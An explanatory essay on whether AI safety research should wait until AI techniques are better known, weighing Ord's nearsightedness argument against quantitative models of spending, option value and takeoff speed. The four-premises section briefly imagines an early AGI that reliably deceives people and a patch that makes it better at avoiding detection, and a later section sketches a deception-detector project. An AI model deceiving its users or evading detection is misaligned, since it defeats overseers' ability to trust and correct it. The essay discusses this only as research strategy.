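# Should AI safety research wait until the techniques are better known?

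## The argument that later safety researchers will know more

AI safety research is the study of how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Technical researchers try to make systems more predictable, easier to inspect and closer to what people want. Strategic researchers work on politics, law and institutions. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, gave the international politics of AI and discouraging arms races as examples. In both kinds of work, many of the harms that worry people most would come from systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers and funders therefore have to judge both whether a project is worth doing and whether to do it now or leave it to people who will know the systems better.

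A model's technique consists of its architecture and its training method. The architecture is the components the model has and the way information passes between them. The training method is how the model learns, such as by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, or by attempting tasks and receiving a reward for success. Techniques change, and the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, dates from 2017.

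Transformative AI means AI that can change the world on the scale of civilisation, for good or ill, and timelines are estimates of when it will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and is described as fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. Deferral means deliberately postponing safety work or its funding. One reason to defer is the information advantage, which is the extra value safety work has when the people doing it know which techniques are in use.

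### Ord's case for waiting

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in July 2014, and later writers have built on or attacked its reasoning. The paper covers all existential risks, meaning those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, with AI as the main example.

Ord imagines someone who considers AI the largest existential risk and spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. That work could lose much of its value in several ways. AI might turn out not to be the most critical danger, or self-improvement not the most critical part of it. Mainstream AI researchers might have solved the problem anyway, or policy to regulate AI research might have mattered more than technical work. Ord adds that people may later build tools that would have made the same work easier. Although nobody could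 blame this researcher for lacking omniscience, Ord does blame her for "making herself unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck", since she could have waited until she had a better idea of what mattered.

Ord calls the underlying difficulty nearsightedness. The further in the future a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is, and how best to act against it. So, other things being equal, an hour of work on the danger is worth more the later it is done.

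The essay gives one estimate of this effect. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The figure isn't based on a calculation, and it combines all the kinds of waste: work on the wrong risk, work that takes the wrong approach, work that others would have done anyway, and work that later tools would have made easier. Only some of that waste comes from not knowing how AI systems work. For example, someone who learns in 2030 that engineered pandemics were the greater danger all along has gained from waiting without learning anything about AI techniques. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much later researchers gain from knowing the techniques.

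A narrower version of the argument, about techniques, appeared two years later. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then director of research at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, was modelling how to divide effort among AI safety projects. In Kumar's account of that work, researchers might spend years making deep neural networks safe and transparent, only for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) to use an entirely different architecture. Kumar thought this likely, and expected AGI to look quite unlike AlphaGo and Watson, the game-playing systems of the time. Cotton-Barratt also warned that work aimed at distant scenarios "might turn out to be completely confused", because the researchers had not been thinking about the right type of thing.

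But nearsightedness can equally be a reason to work on nearer risks instead of waiting. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, argues that near-term risks deserve more attention because people can target them better. A researcher who can't foresee what AI will look like in thirty years could postpone her project, or she could start today in case advanced AI arrives in five. The right choice depends on how likely the early arrival is.

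In 2014 Ord thought this fairly unlikely. He relied on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Their median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among respondents from a "Top 100" of AI researchers. Ord estimated that this left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk would occur, which he considered long enough for nearsightedness to do great damage to specific research and for slow investments to produce results.

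Ord's own dates have since moved closer. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an August 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, with an 80 per cent interval from about three years to more than a hundred years away. The 2014 essay used a somewhat different threshold, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Still, a median wait of about twelve years is less than half the shortest wait he assumed then, and the essay's advice depends heavily on there being decades left.

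### What Ord wanted done first

Ord proposed moving each kind of labour to the period when it has a comparative advantage. He did not propose that people who worry about AI sit idle, and he named four effects that make some labour worth more when it comes early.

Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction and changing it if not. Ord's example is a movement that trains many specialists in one particular risk when it should be developing people with general skills. The sooner somebody notices the mistake, the fewer years the movement spends going in the wrong direction. Ord counted his own essay as course setting.

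Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. A university degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because there are more years left to use it. Organisations can similarly benefit from becoming more efficient early, and above all from lowering their risk of collapse.

Ord defined growth as using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money in the stock market might earn a few per cent a year after inflation and so buy twice as much work in two or three decades. Recruiting people can increase the supply of labour much faster for a while, since recruits recruit others. Ord thought an hour spent early on building a movement could very well yield a hundred extra hours later. He warned that growth levels off once the people most inclined to join have joined, and that a movement that expands too quickly may fill with noise, lose its original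 values or fall apart.

Serial depth is the number of stages in a piece of work that must be done in order. For example, builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, even with more workers. If protection against a risk needs many successive stages of novel research, some of that research has to start early, because adding people late will not speed it up by much. Ord cited *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on why extra programmers do not rescue late software projects. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, and he could not tell how the gain compared with the loss from working on the wrong problem.

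The uncertainty about serial depth matters more than Ord's brief treatment suggests. Course setting, self-improvement and growth all favour preparatory work, which means choosing priorities, training people, raising funds and building institutions that later researchers will use. Such work suffers little from nearsightedness, because money, political influence and committed people remain useful whatever the final problem turns out to be. Of the four considerations, only serial depth is a reason to do early direct work (research or policy aimed at a specific risk) for its own results. Anyone who believes that safety research needs fifteen years of consecutive steps, rather than the two in Ord's examples, can accept the rest of the essay and still reject its advice about research.

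Ord thought the best career advice would change over the decades, from movement building and course setting, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. He suggested that early labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If that figure and the "tenth" for early research share a baseline, preparatory work in 2014 was a hundred times as valuable as direct work. Both numbers are guesses, and the essay ends by asking for quantitative models.

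Ord allowed some direct research early on. Specialists may have to study a risk to find out whether it is credible, or which part of it deserves attention. Published results may give a young field the academic standing it needs to attract mainstream scientists. Donors and recruits will not support a cause for long if it remains abstract. Ord held that in each case the research is justified by its effect on course setting, self-improvement or growth.

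Preparatory work is a broader category than it looks. Researchers can plausibly claim that almost any early safety project will teach the field something about where the danger lies, or train the people who carry it out. A laboratory experiment on a present-day model might be direct work if the researchers hope to use the resulting method on dangerous systems, and preparatory work if they mainly want to learn whether a feared behaviour occurs at all. Ord's distinction sorts projects by how they are supposed to help, so two people in the same laboratory could disagree about how to classify their project.

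### Knowledge, numbers and tools

The claim that later researchers will know more is often made alongside two others, that there will be more researchers and that they will have better tools. The three are easy to confuse because each can be a reason to wait. Ord includes all three in his list of the ways early work goes to waste.

Later safety researchers may know more about the design of dangerous systems, be more numerous and have better tools, but these are separate advantages, because each could change while the others stayed fixed. Suppose the number of researchers and the quality of their software never changed, but in ten years everybody knew the design of the first dangerous system. Work done then would benefit from that knowledge alone. Now suppose the field grew a hundredfold while the design stayed unknown. One researcher's contribution today would probably matter less, because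 many others would later cover the same ground, but those others would not know any better which design to prepare for. Better tools would help in another way, since an AI assistant that runs experiments overnight saves labour even for someone who studies the same architecture as before.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a reply to Ord in favour of some early direct work, treated nearsightedness and the amount of later work as separate considerations. Lizka Vaintrob and colleagues (2026) also separated them in *Which questions can't we punt?*, a more recent case for deferral in AI strategy, the study of how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI. They argued that strategists should postpone many questions about very advanced systems, because people in a world with somewhat better AI will have both AI labour to put on those questions and "less nearsightedness".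 They relied mostly on the point about labour. They guessed that capacity for strategic research would reach a hundred times its present level in about five years, with a range from 1.5 to 15, and that this could make much of today's research orders of magnitude less valuable unless it helps before then.

In a 2026 comment on that essay, Ord calculated how such an increase in later work would affect the value of starting now. Suppose a topic has an even chance of receiving more than a hundred times as much work before anyone needs the answer, and otherwise receives no appreciable extra work. A contribution today keeps less than one per cent of its value if the extra work arrives and all of it if not, so on average it keeps about half. If the increase is 90 per cent likely, the contribution keeps about a tenth. Ord doubted that one could often be more than 90 per cent confident. He concluded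 that researchers should consider the prospect of later work when choosing a topic but not rule topics out because of it, since the best project in one area is fairly often more than twice as good as the best in another.

That arithmetic would hold even if later workers understood AI no better than people do now. Conversely, if the first dangerous systems use today's techniques, today's researchers already have most of the information advantage and will gain little more by waiting, even if the field grows and its tools improve enormously.

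### Four premises

Steven Byrnes (2023) describes and rejects this argument in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*. "Endgame safety" is his term for safety work left until just before, or even after, developers have AGI algorithms that could get irreversibly out of control. According to the argument he rejects, researchers at that point will know how AGI works and will probably have test results from early versions, so the field should shift resources from present work to endgame work. Byrnes agrees that some safety work has to wait. For example, nobody can test the effect of a bug in a particular line of source code until that code exists. But he doesn't think it follows that most safety work has to wait.

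The argument for waiting needs four premises to hold for any given project, and strong premises don't make up for a weak one. For example, waiting until 2035 because research would be ten times as productive then does no good if the danger comes in 2033.

1. Later researchers will know more about the systems that matter. Time alone guarantees that they will know more about the systems of their own day. Those may still differ from the system that proves dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares press this point in the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the page *A Closer Look at Before and After*. An AI's mind is likely to change a good deal on the way to superintelligence, they argue, so anyone who applies lessons from the earlier mind to the later one relies on an untested theory of how minds change. If they are right, waiting narrows the gap in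 knowledge without closing it.

2. The knowledge makes their work more productive. Seeing a problem and being able to solve it are different things. Byrnes imagines a researcher with early AGI code that reliably deceives people. She may have no idea how to stop it. She may apply a patch that hides the deception and makes the system better at avoiding detection. Or she may find that the whole approach is wrong, with no time left to begin another. The size of the gain also depends on transfer, which means a safety method developed on one kind of AI system continuing to work on another. Where methods transfer well, people who started early in ignorance of the final technique have lost little.

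3. Enough time remains to use the knowledge. Byrnes expects a severe time crunch near the end, because a careful developer that holds back will fear that a less careful one will not. Hiring ten times as many people will not make the work go ten times as fast, least of all conceptual work, which he thinks is likely to take years. A fast takeoff would tighten the limit further. How much of this a project can tolerate depends on what it gains by waiting. On the crudest accounting, which ignores everything except productivity and the deadline, a tenfold gain justifies waiting if there is better than a one-in-ten chance of still being in time. A gain of a quarter requires a chance above 80 per cent. In the 2026 interview Ord estimated that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value because AI could arrive first. Putting off the start of the same project can only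 raise that risk.

4. Other work does not depend on this work. Early hints about safety can influence which approach to AI developers pursue, according to Byrnes, whereas a rival approach would struggle to catch up once one path to AGI is well known and nearly complete. Research now also produces people who can train or lead the larger workforce of later years. Even Vaintrob and colleagues, who would have strategists assume by default that late-stage questions can wait, make an exception here. They would postpone the design of legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents, since better information and help from AI should make most of it much easier. But they would begin now on how entities of vastly different scales could live together in healthy ways. The answer may not matter until much later, and reaching it could take new theory and a great deal of serial time.

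## Mathematical models of when to do safety work

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt built two of the quantitative models that Ord had asked for. They deal with the conflict between two of the premises above, that later researchers will know more and that AI may arrive before they can use what they know. Cotton-Barratt divided the future into an early scenario, in which people first face roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and a later one, in which they first face it in 20 to 70 years. He asked in which scenario one extra unit of safety work would do more good.

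### Why extra effort is worth less as it accumulates

The answer depends on how quickly extra work loses value as the total grows. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumed that researchers solve a problem completely once they have put in a certain amount of work, and not at all before that. Nobody knows the amount in advance, and for a problem like economical fusion power or a concrete description of human values, people may not know it even to the nearest power of ten.

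Someone that ignorant has no reason to favour one order of magnitude over the next. Cotton-Barratt therefore treated every doubling within the plausible range as equally likely to contain the answer. If a is the smallest plausible amount of work and b the largest, then after x units of work

chance of success = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

and the chance that one more unit makes the difference is the slope of that curve:

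value of one more unit = 1 / (x × ln(b/a))

If solving a problem takes somewhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, each doubling of effort within that range adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years takes a hundred times as much work as going from 10 to 20, so each researcher-year adds a hundredth as much. The term ln(b/a) matters less, because widening the range from three powers of ten to six only halves what each researcher-year adds. Cotton-Barratt dropped the term from his simple model, which leaves the value of an extra unit proportional to 1/x.

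The x in this formula is the total work people will do before they need the answer, including work nobody has started yet. A unit of work done today makes a difference only if the total would otherwise have fallen just short of what was needed. A large future workforce therefore lowers the value of present work, as in Ord's 2026 arithmetic.

The logarithmic rule is a way of handling ignorance, and it fails where people know more. For example, if a slow method is certain to succeed after a known amount of work, much of the probability belongs at that amount. Some evidence suggests that whole research fields roughly follow the rule. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States had grown about linearly while resources grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. But he also cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number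 of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in young ones. Extra work loses value more slowly under a square-root rule, and AI safety was a very young field in 2015.

### Early and late arrival compared

Write S for the early ("soon") scenario and L for the later one. The value of a unit of work done now, v, depends on the probability of the scenario, p, on how relevant present work will be when AI arrives, n, and on the total resources that the problem will have received by then, r. Dividing the value of work on S by the value of work on L gives

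v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

The resource ratio is inverted because each unit of resources is worth less when the total is larger. The factor n accounts for nearsightedness by comparing the usefulness of work done now with that of work done when AI has nearly arrived. If work done now on a scenario would be a third as useful as last-minute work, n is 1/3.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people estimated the probabilities after a discussion. He had five estimates for each of the other two ratios, made without discussion.

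| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total resources, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Product of the column | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |

With the median estimates, early arrival is less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but work aimed at it is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable, mainly because the later problem will receive ten times the resources. With the lowest estimates, work on the late scenario is about eight times as valuable as work on the early one, and with the highest, work on the early one is about 150 times as valuable. These two results combine different people's most extreme answers, so perhaps nobody held either view. But Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

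The result also depends heavily on the logarithmic rule. If the field followed a square-root rule instead, the same estimates would give a factor of about 3.2 for resources rather than 10, and the product of the medians would fall from 3.3 to 1.04. The preference for the early scenario would almost disappear.

The calculation so far assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes that it does. Work on each problem leads to more work and the total grows exponentially, so raising the total by 1 per cent today keeps it 1 per cent higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase is worth the same whenever people need the answer. A unit of work is therefore worth more on a problem that has received less work so far, because it is a larger percentage of the total. Five colleagues estimated how much past work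 the later problem has received compared with the early one, and their median answer was three times as much. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie in between. He concluded that neither scenario is orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one can easily outweigh a typical opportunity in the other. He also thought the results weakly favoured more work on early arrival, and that work on late arrival should aim mainly at attracting more people and attention. The estimates he used were a few colleagues' guesses from 2015, and at least one is out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting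 methods, finds that several independent methods now give earlier dates. With even odds between the two scenarios and no other change, the ratio of 3.3 would become 15. The other ratios will have changed too, so 15 is not a current estimate either.

Nearsightedness also favours present work on near systems, whose techniques people can already see or guess, and the relevance ratio measures this effect. A researcher in 2015 who fully accepted Ord's account of how hard it is to foresee the AI of 2070 had grounds to work on the AI of 2030 instead. Four of the five colleagues put the ratio at 1 or more, as one would expect, and the fifth put it at 0.5.

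The choice of scenario also affects the kind of research worth doing. Cotton-Barratt suggested that if AI might come soon, researchers could assume a particular kind of AI and solve the problem for that case. With more time, a comprehensive approach might be better. He favoured a portfolio of separate efforts over a search for one strategy that suits both scenarios.

He suspected that people would also neglect the early scenario because of hindsight. If AI does not come soon, the early date will usually look as if it had never been likely. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards, even if it was a good bet when it began.

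### When saving the effort pays

Cotton-Barratt compared two ways to use effort now. A funder can also save the effort and use it in the later scenario, once people know more. He did not calculate when saving would be better, so the following example is not his, although it uses his median estimates.

Let a unit of work done today on the later scenario be worth 1. The same unit spent today on the early scenario is then worth 3.3. If the funder saves the unit until the later scenario is close, and research has become twice as productive by then, it is worth 2. Spending it now on the early scenario would achieve 65 per cent more. If research becomes ten times as productive, which is Ord's guess for specific research, the saved unit is worth 10, or about three times as much as working now. Saving is better only if later work is more than 3.3 times as productive. The 3.3 already accounts for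 the risk that AI comes early and the savings go unused, because it includes the probabilities of the two scenarios.

A tenfold gain is less decisive than this suggests, because the gain and the relevance ratio are not independent. If better knowledge is the only reason later work is more productive, a tenfold gain means that present work on the later scenario is a tenth as relevant as last-minute work, so n(L) is 0.1. With the median relevance ratio of 1.5, n(S) must then be 0.15. Anyone who accepts both figures therefore has to believe that in 2015 even research aimed at AI arriving within twenty years was only 15 per cent as relevant as research done just before it arrives.

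Effort saved for the later scenario is fully relevant when it is used, so working now on the early scenario is worth 0.22 × 10 × n(S), or 2.2 × n(S), times as much as saving. The two are equal when n(S) is about 0.45, so the funder should spend now if present work on near systems keeps more than 45 per cent of its relevance, and save if it keeps less. The decision therefore depends on how well people understand the AI of the next few years, and even someone very pessimistic about predicting AI fifty years from now may find no reason to wait.

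### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a general account of when to wait for information. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced quasi-option value, which is the value of the information that someone gains by delaying a decision that cannot be undone. The idea came out of environmental economics. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares it with a later result by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck about irreversible business investments.

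The standard example, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* sets out in full, is a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farming. The numbers here are invented. Farming is worth 60 in each of two periods. The forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth 180, if it turns out to contain something valuable such as a useful genetic resource, or 10, if it doesn't. Clearing now yields 60 + 60 = 120. Committing now to keep the forest for good yields 20 + 95 = 115 on average. An owner who compares only those two options clears the forest.

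But the owner can also wait one period to find out what the forest is worth. If it is worth 180, she keeps it. If it is worth 10, she clears it and farms for 60. Waiting yields 20 + (0.5 × 180) + (0.5 × 60) = 140 on average, which is 20 more than the better of the two immediate commitments. That extra 20 is the quasi-option value, and it exists only because clearing is irreversible and she will learn something by waiting.

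The forest owner risks nothing by waiting, since the forest will still be there. Under that assumption, the model seems to favour deferring safety research, because money spent on the wrong technique is gone, whereas unspent money can still fund research on the right one. Suppose instead that fire has a 40 per cent chance of destroying the forest at the end of the first period, leaving land fit only for farming. A firebreak would prevent this, at a cost of 10 that she cannot recover. If she puts off building it until she knows what the forest is worth, her average return is (0.4 × 80) + (0.6 × 140) = 116, which is less than the 120 from clearing at once. If she builds it at once, her average return is 140 − 10 = 130. She should therefore build the firebreak before she knows what the forest is worth, because without it the forest may burn before she can use that information.

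An AI catastrophe, like the fire, is irreversible, so the usual advice to wait can become advice to act, but only if early action protects well enough. A firebreak that always works saves the owner 24 on average. If she does not know which way the wind will blow and her firebreak has a one-in-ten chance of standing in the right place, it saves 2.4 on average and still costs 10, so she shouldn't build it. The chance has to be above about 58 per cent before building the firebreak and waiting yields more than the 120 she can get by clearing the forest at once. Nearsightedness therefore counts against early research even when harm is irreversible.

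The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where both the cost of cutting emissions and the warming itself may be irreversible. It also cautions against assuming that quasi-option value is large. In one of the few attempts to measure it, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that quasi-option value justified keeping more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right. For AI safety, the corresponding estimates would be the probability that advanced AI arrives early and the relevance of present research.

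Building a dangerous AI system is the step most like clearing the forest, so the classic argument for waiting applies more naturally to AI development than to safety research. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models development this way, with restraint now preserving the option to stop later if people learn that the technology is too dangerous. The model also includes learning by doing, which makes a pause less attractive because people can discover some facts about a technology only by developing it further. The paper judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. Safety researchers also come to know the techniques through learning by doing, so a pause in development would give them more time but delay some of the knowledge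 they are waiting for.

### Spending a fund over several decades

The calculations above treat the choice as one made at a single moment. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) instead calculates a spending schedule, assuming that one funder controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. Research and influence build up with spending and decay over time. Together they determine how prepared the world is for AGI. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra preparedness helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder chooses the schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI.

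With the default inputs, the stock of research R changes each year by

x^0.3 − 0.03 × R

where x is that year's spending on research. The exponent means that doubling the spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. The 0.03 means that existing research loses about 3 per cent of its value every year as it becomes less relevant or people forget it. The default starting fund is 4 billion dollars, and its annual return begins at 20 per cent and declines towards 8.5 per cent.

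Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases, combining three median dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrives in the first year, the chance of success is 25 per cent at the easy level, 10 per cent at the medium level and 4 per cent at the hard level. The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
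|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

All nine figures are higher than the community's actual rate, which Cook and Corlouer put at 3 per cent at most. The hard row has both the highest and the lowest figure because of the S-shaped curve. A funder who faces a hard problem has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve before an early deadline, but does better to let the money grow first if the deadline is decades away. The gain from good timing also varies. The best schedule is about 39 per cent better than spending a constant 4 per cent a year in the medium case with a 2030 median, but less than 2 per cent better in the hard case with a 2050 median.

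In a later extension, Cook drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges instead of fixing them. The best constant rate was then 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8 per cent before then and 6 per cent afterwards. Cook called these results preliminary because they rest on few samples.

The information advantage plays only a small part in this model. The returns to spending stay the same throughout, so better knowledge of the techniques does not make a dollar spent on research in 2035 buy more than a dollar spent in 2022. Waiting helps with nearsightedness only because later research has fewer years in which to lose value. At 3 per cent a year, research takes 77 years to lose nine-tenths of its value, which is far slower than Ord guessed.

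Cook and Corlouer assume by default that research loses 3 per cent of its value a year, but one of their own estimates implies a faster loss. They guessed that between 1 and 30 per cent of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. Over 28 years, that implies a loss of about 4 to 16 per cent a year for such research. At 16 per cent, research loses nine-tenths of its value in about 14 years. They assume by default that influence decays much faster than research, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because developers whom the community has influenced may lose ground to others. Ord, by contrast, had treated political influence as a resource that keeps its value while research becomes outdated.

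The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive. People who wait would hope to use what they have learned during such a period. Cook and Corlouer note that late spending might do more good because it would be clearer what AGI will look like, but they conclude that the returns to late research would be very low, citing panic, secrecy and the difficulty of hiring. Their default assumption is that doubling the research budget in those months yields only 3.5 per cent more new research. Even so, a six-month alarm in which the funder can spend a tenth of the fund raises the measure of success by 36 per cent. To their surprise, it also raises the best rate of spending beforehand, so in their model the prospect of a useful final period is no reason to hold money back.

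These results depend on about 40 inputs, which Cook chose after at least five minutes' thought each, "sometimes no more". One input, the starting fund, was soon out of date. It drew on an estimate of 32.3 billion dollars for the whole community, more than half of it the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after publication. The loss also lowers the best spending rate, because a poorer funder in this model should save a larger share to reach the steep part of the curve later. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a rival model in which the best rate is never above 5 per cent a year, even if AGI comes soon. Both models favour faster spending when timelines are short, but they differ widely in how much faster.

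### Pausing to learn during takeoff

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to months instead of decades. It models an 18-month takeoff, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. A laboratory may pause development once, for a year, and move the freed computing power into safety research. The paper examines when the pause should begin. If it begins later, the laboratory can study stronger models, which may teach it more, and its findings have less time to go out of date before the most dangerous systems appear.

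If what the laboratory learns keeps its value, a month of pause is worth

m × A − w

where m is the protection that a month of research adds, A is all the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model running for that month. With constant productivity, the formula favours an early pause. As development goes on, less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the model that the laboratory keeps running becomes more dangerous. In Gan's main scenario the value of a month is highest at the start and turns negative in the seventeenth month.

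Gan then tests the two conditions that ought to favour waiting. In the scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent without a pause and 15 per cent with an immediate one. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best time to start the pause is still the beginning. If half of early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time moves to the third month, but the gain from waiting is negligible. Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both conditions hold. The best time to start is then just after the ninth month, and the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause.

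So a threefold gain in productivity is worth only about three percentage points here, and nothing unless early knowledge also fades, because the danger that builds up during the wait cancels most of the gain. The probabilities are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines how a laboratory should spread safety research over the takeoff if it takes the computing power from paying customers. The safety share should start high and fall relative to the customers' share. This order reverses only if the productivity of safety research grows by more than 5.5 per cent a month. If the growth comes from studying more capable models, productivity must also more than triple over the 18-month takeoff. Ord's tenfold gain would meet the second condition if it arrived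 within that time, but he had decades in mind.

### What the models leave out

Each of these models treats all safety research alike. Cotton-Barratt uses one relevance figure for each scenario, and Cook and Corlouer use one rate of decay for all research. In practice, a tool for inspecting one architecture might lose nearly all its value when the architecture changes, while a method for testing whether any system deceives its users might lose very little. A funder who applied an average of the two to both projects would start the inspection tool too early or the deception test too late.

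The models also ignore some of what early research might change. Cook and Corlouer assume that safety spending affects neither the date of AGI nor the progress of AI capabilities. Neither their equations nor Cotton-Barratt's allow early findings to influence which kind of AI developers choose to build, the benefit Byrnes stresses. If that influence is real, the models will undervalue early work. But Cook and Corlouer say their model's biggest weakness is that it accounts poorly for research other people would do anyway. Such research would make a funder's own early spending less valuable, especially with long timelines.

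More arithmetic cannot determine how productive safety research is or how quickly it goes out of date. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. The models can still show which estimates affect the result most. In Cotton-Barratt's model, raising the probability of AI's early arrival from its median to its highest estimate multiplies the result by nearly eight, while the same change in the relevance of present work only doubles it. Any case for waiting therefore depends heavily on when AI is likely to arrive, and people still disagree about how to weigh this, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) illustrates.

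## How fast AI progress limits the case for waiting

The case for waiting depends on when dangerous systems arrive and on how long people have between learning what those systems are like and needing protection from them. Putting off a project until the technique is known helps only if that interval is longer than the project. Takeoff, the period between the first systems of roughly human ability and far more capable ones, is likely to be an important part of the interval, because the earlier systems could teach researchers a good deal about the later ones.

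The interval could start at some point other than takeoff, and readers of Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* (2022) disagreed about when. One called the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a key variable, and guessed that each doubling of it could be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future. Another thought the interval was probably negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of, for example by using a genetic algorithm, which varies programs at random and keeps the ones that perform best. A third suggested that people may already know the basic shape, if AGI turns out to be a very large transformer trained on human feedback. On either of these last two views there is little reason to wait, because the knowledge would come too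 late to use or is already available.

### One project in two takeoffs

Suppose a team wants to build a deception detector, a tool that reads a model's internal activity and flags when the model is misleading its users. In this hypothetical schedule, the team needs 6 months to work out how the architecture represents information, 12 months to build the detector, 6 months to test it on models that deceive people, and 12 months to fix the faults and persuade developers to install it. Each stage depends on the one before, so the project takes three years.

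Suppose the team waits until takeoff begins, and takeoff lasts eight months. When it ends, the team is two months into building the detector and has nothing usable. A rival team that started three years earlier, on the previous architecture, has a finished detector when takeoff begins, but it is for the wrong kind of model. If the rival team can adapt it in six months, it finishes two months before takeoff ends. If adapting it takes a year, the rival team finishes four months too late, so starting early can also fail.

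If takeoff instead lasts ten years, the team that waited finishes after three. Even if the detector fails completely and the team has to start over, it finishes with four years left. The rivals are ready at least two years sooner, which matters a lot if systems become dangerous in the second year of takeoff but very little if they become dangerous in the eighth. To get that lead, the rivals spent three years working on an architecture that developers have since abandoned.

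### How long takeoff might last

In a 2014 essay for the Oxford research group Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days, and slow if it took years or decades. They did not estimate which was more likely.

In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Tom Davidson estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of economic tasks to 100 per cent, with tasks weighted by their importance to the 2022 economy. He divides the increase in "effective compute" needed to get from one to the other by the rate at which developers increase it. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.

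| | Distance (powers of ten) | Speed (powers of ten a year) | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

The median speed is a little above the previous decade's rate of about tenfold a year. Davidson expected growth in spending to slow but AI to speed up work on chips and algorithms. He also thought superintelligence would more likely than not follow full automation within 12 months.

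Davidson called a three-year takeoff "pretty fast", although it is slow by the 2014 definition. The label matters less than which projects could be finished in that time. The detector team would need all three years, and would finish just as AI became able to do every economic task. Davidson points out that a faster takeoff leaves less time to study AIs similar to the ones that will threaten human survival. It also gives fewer warning shots, so governments and companies are slower to agree that there is a problem.

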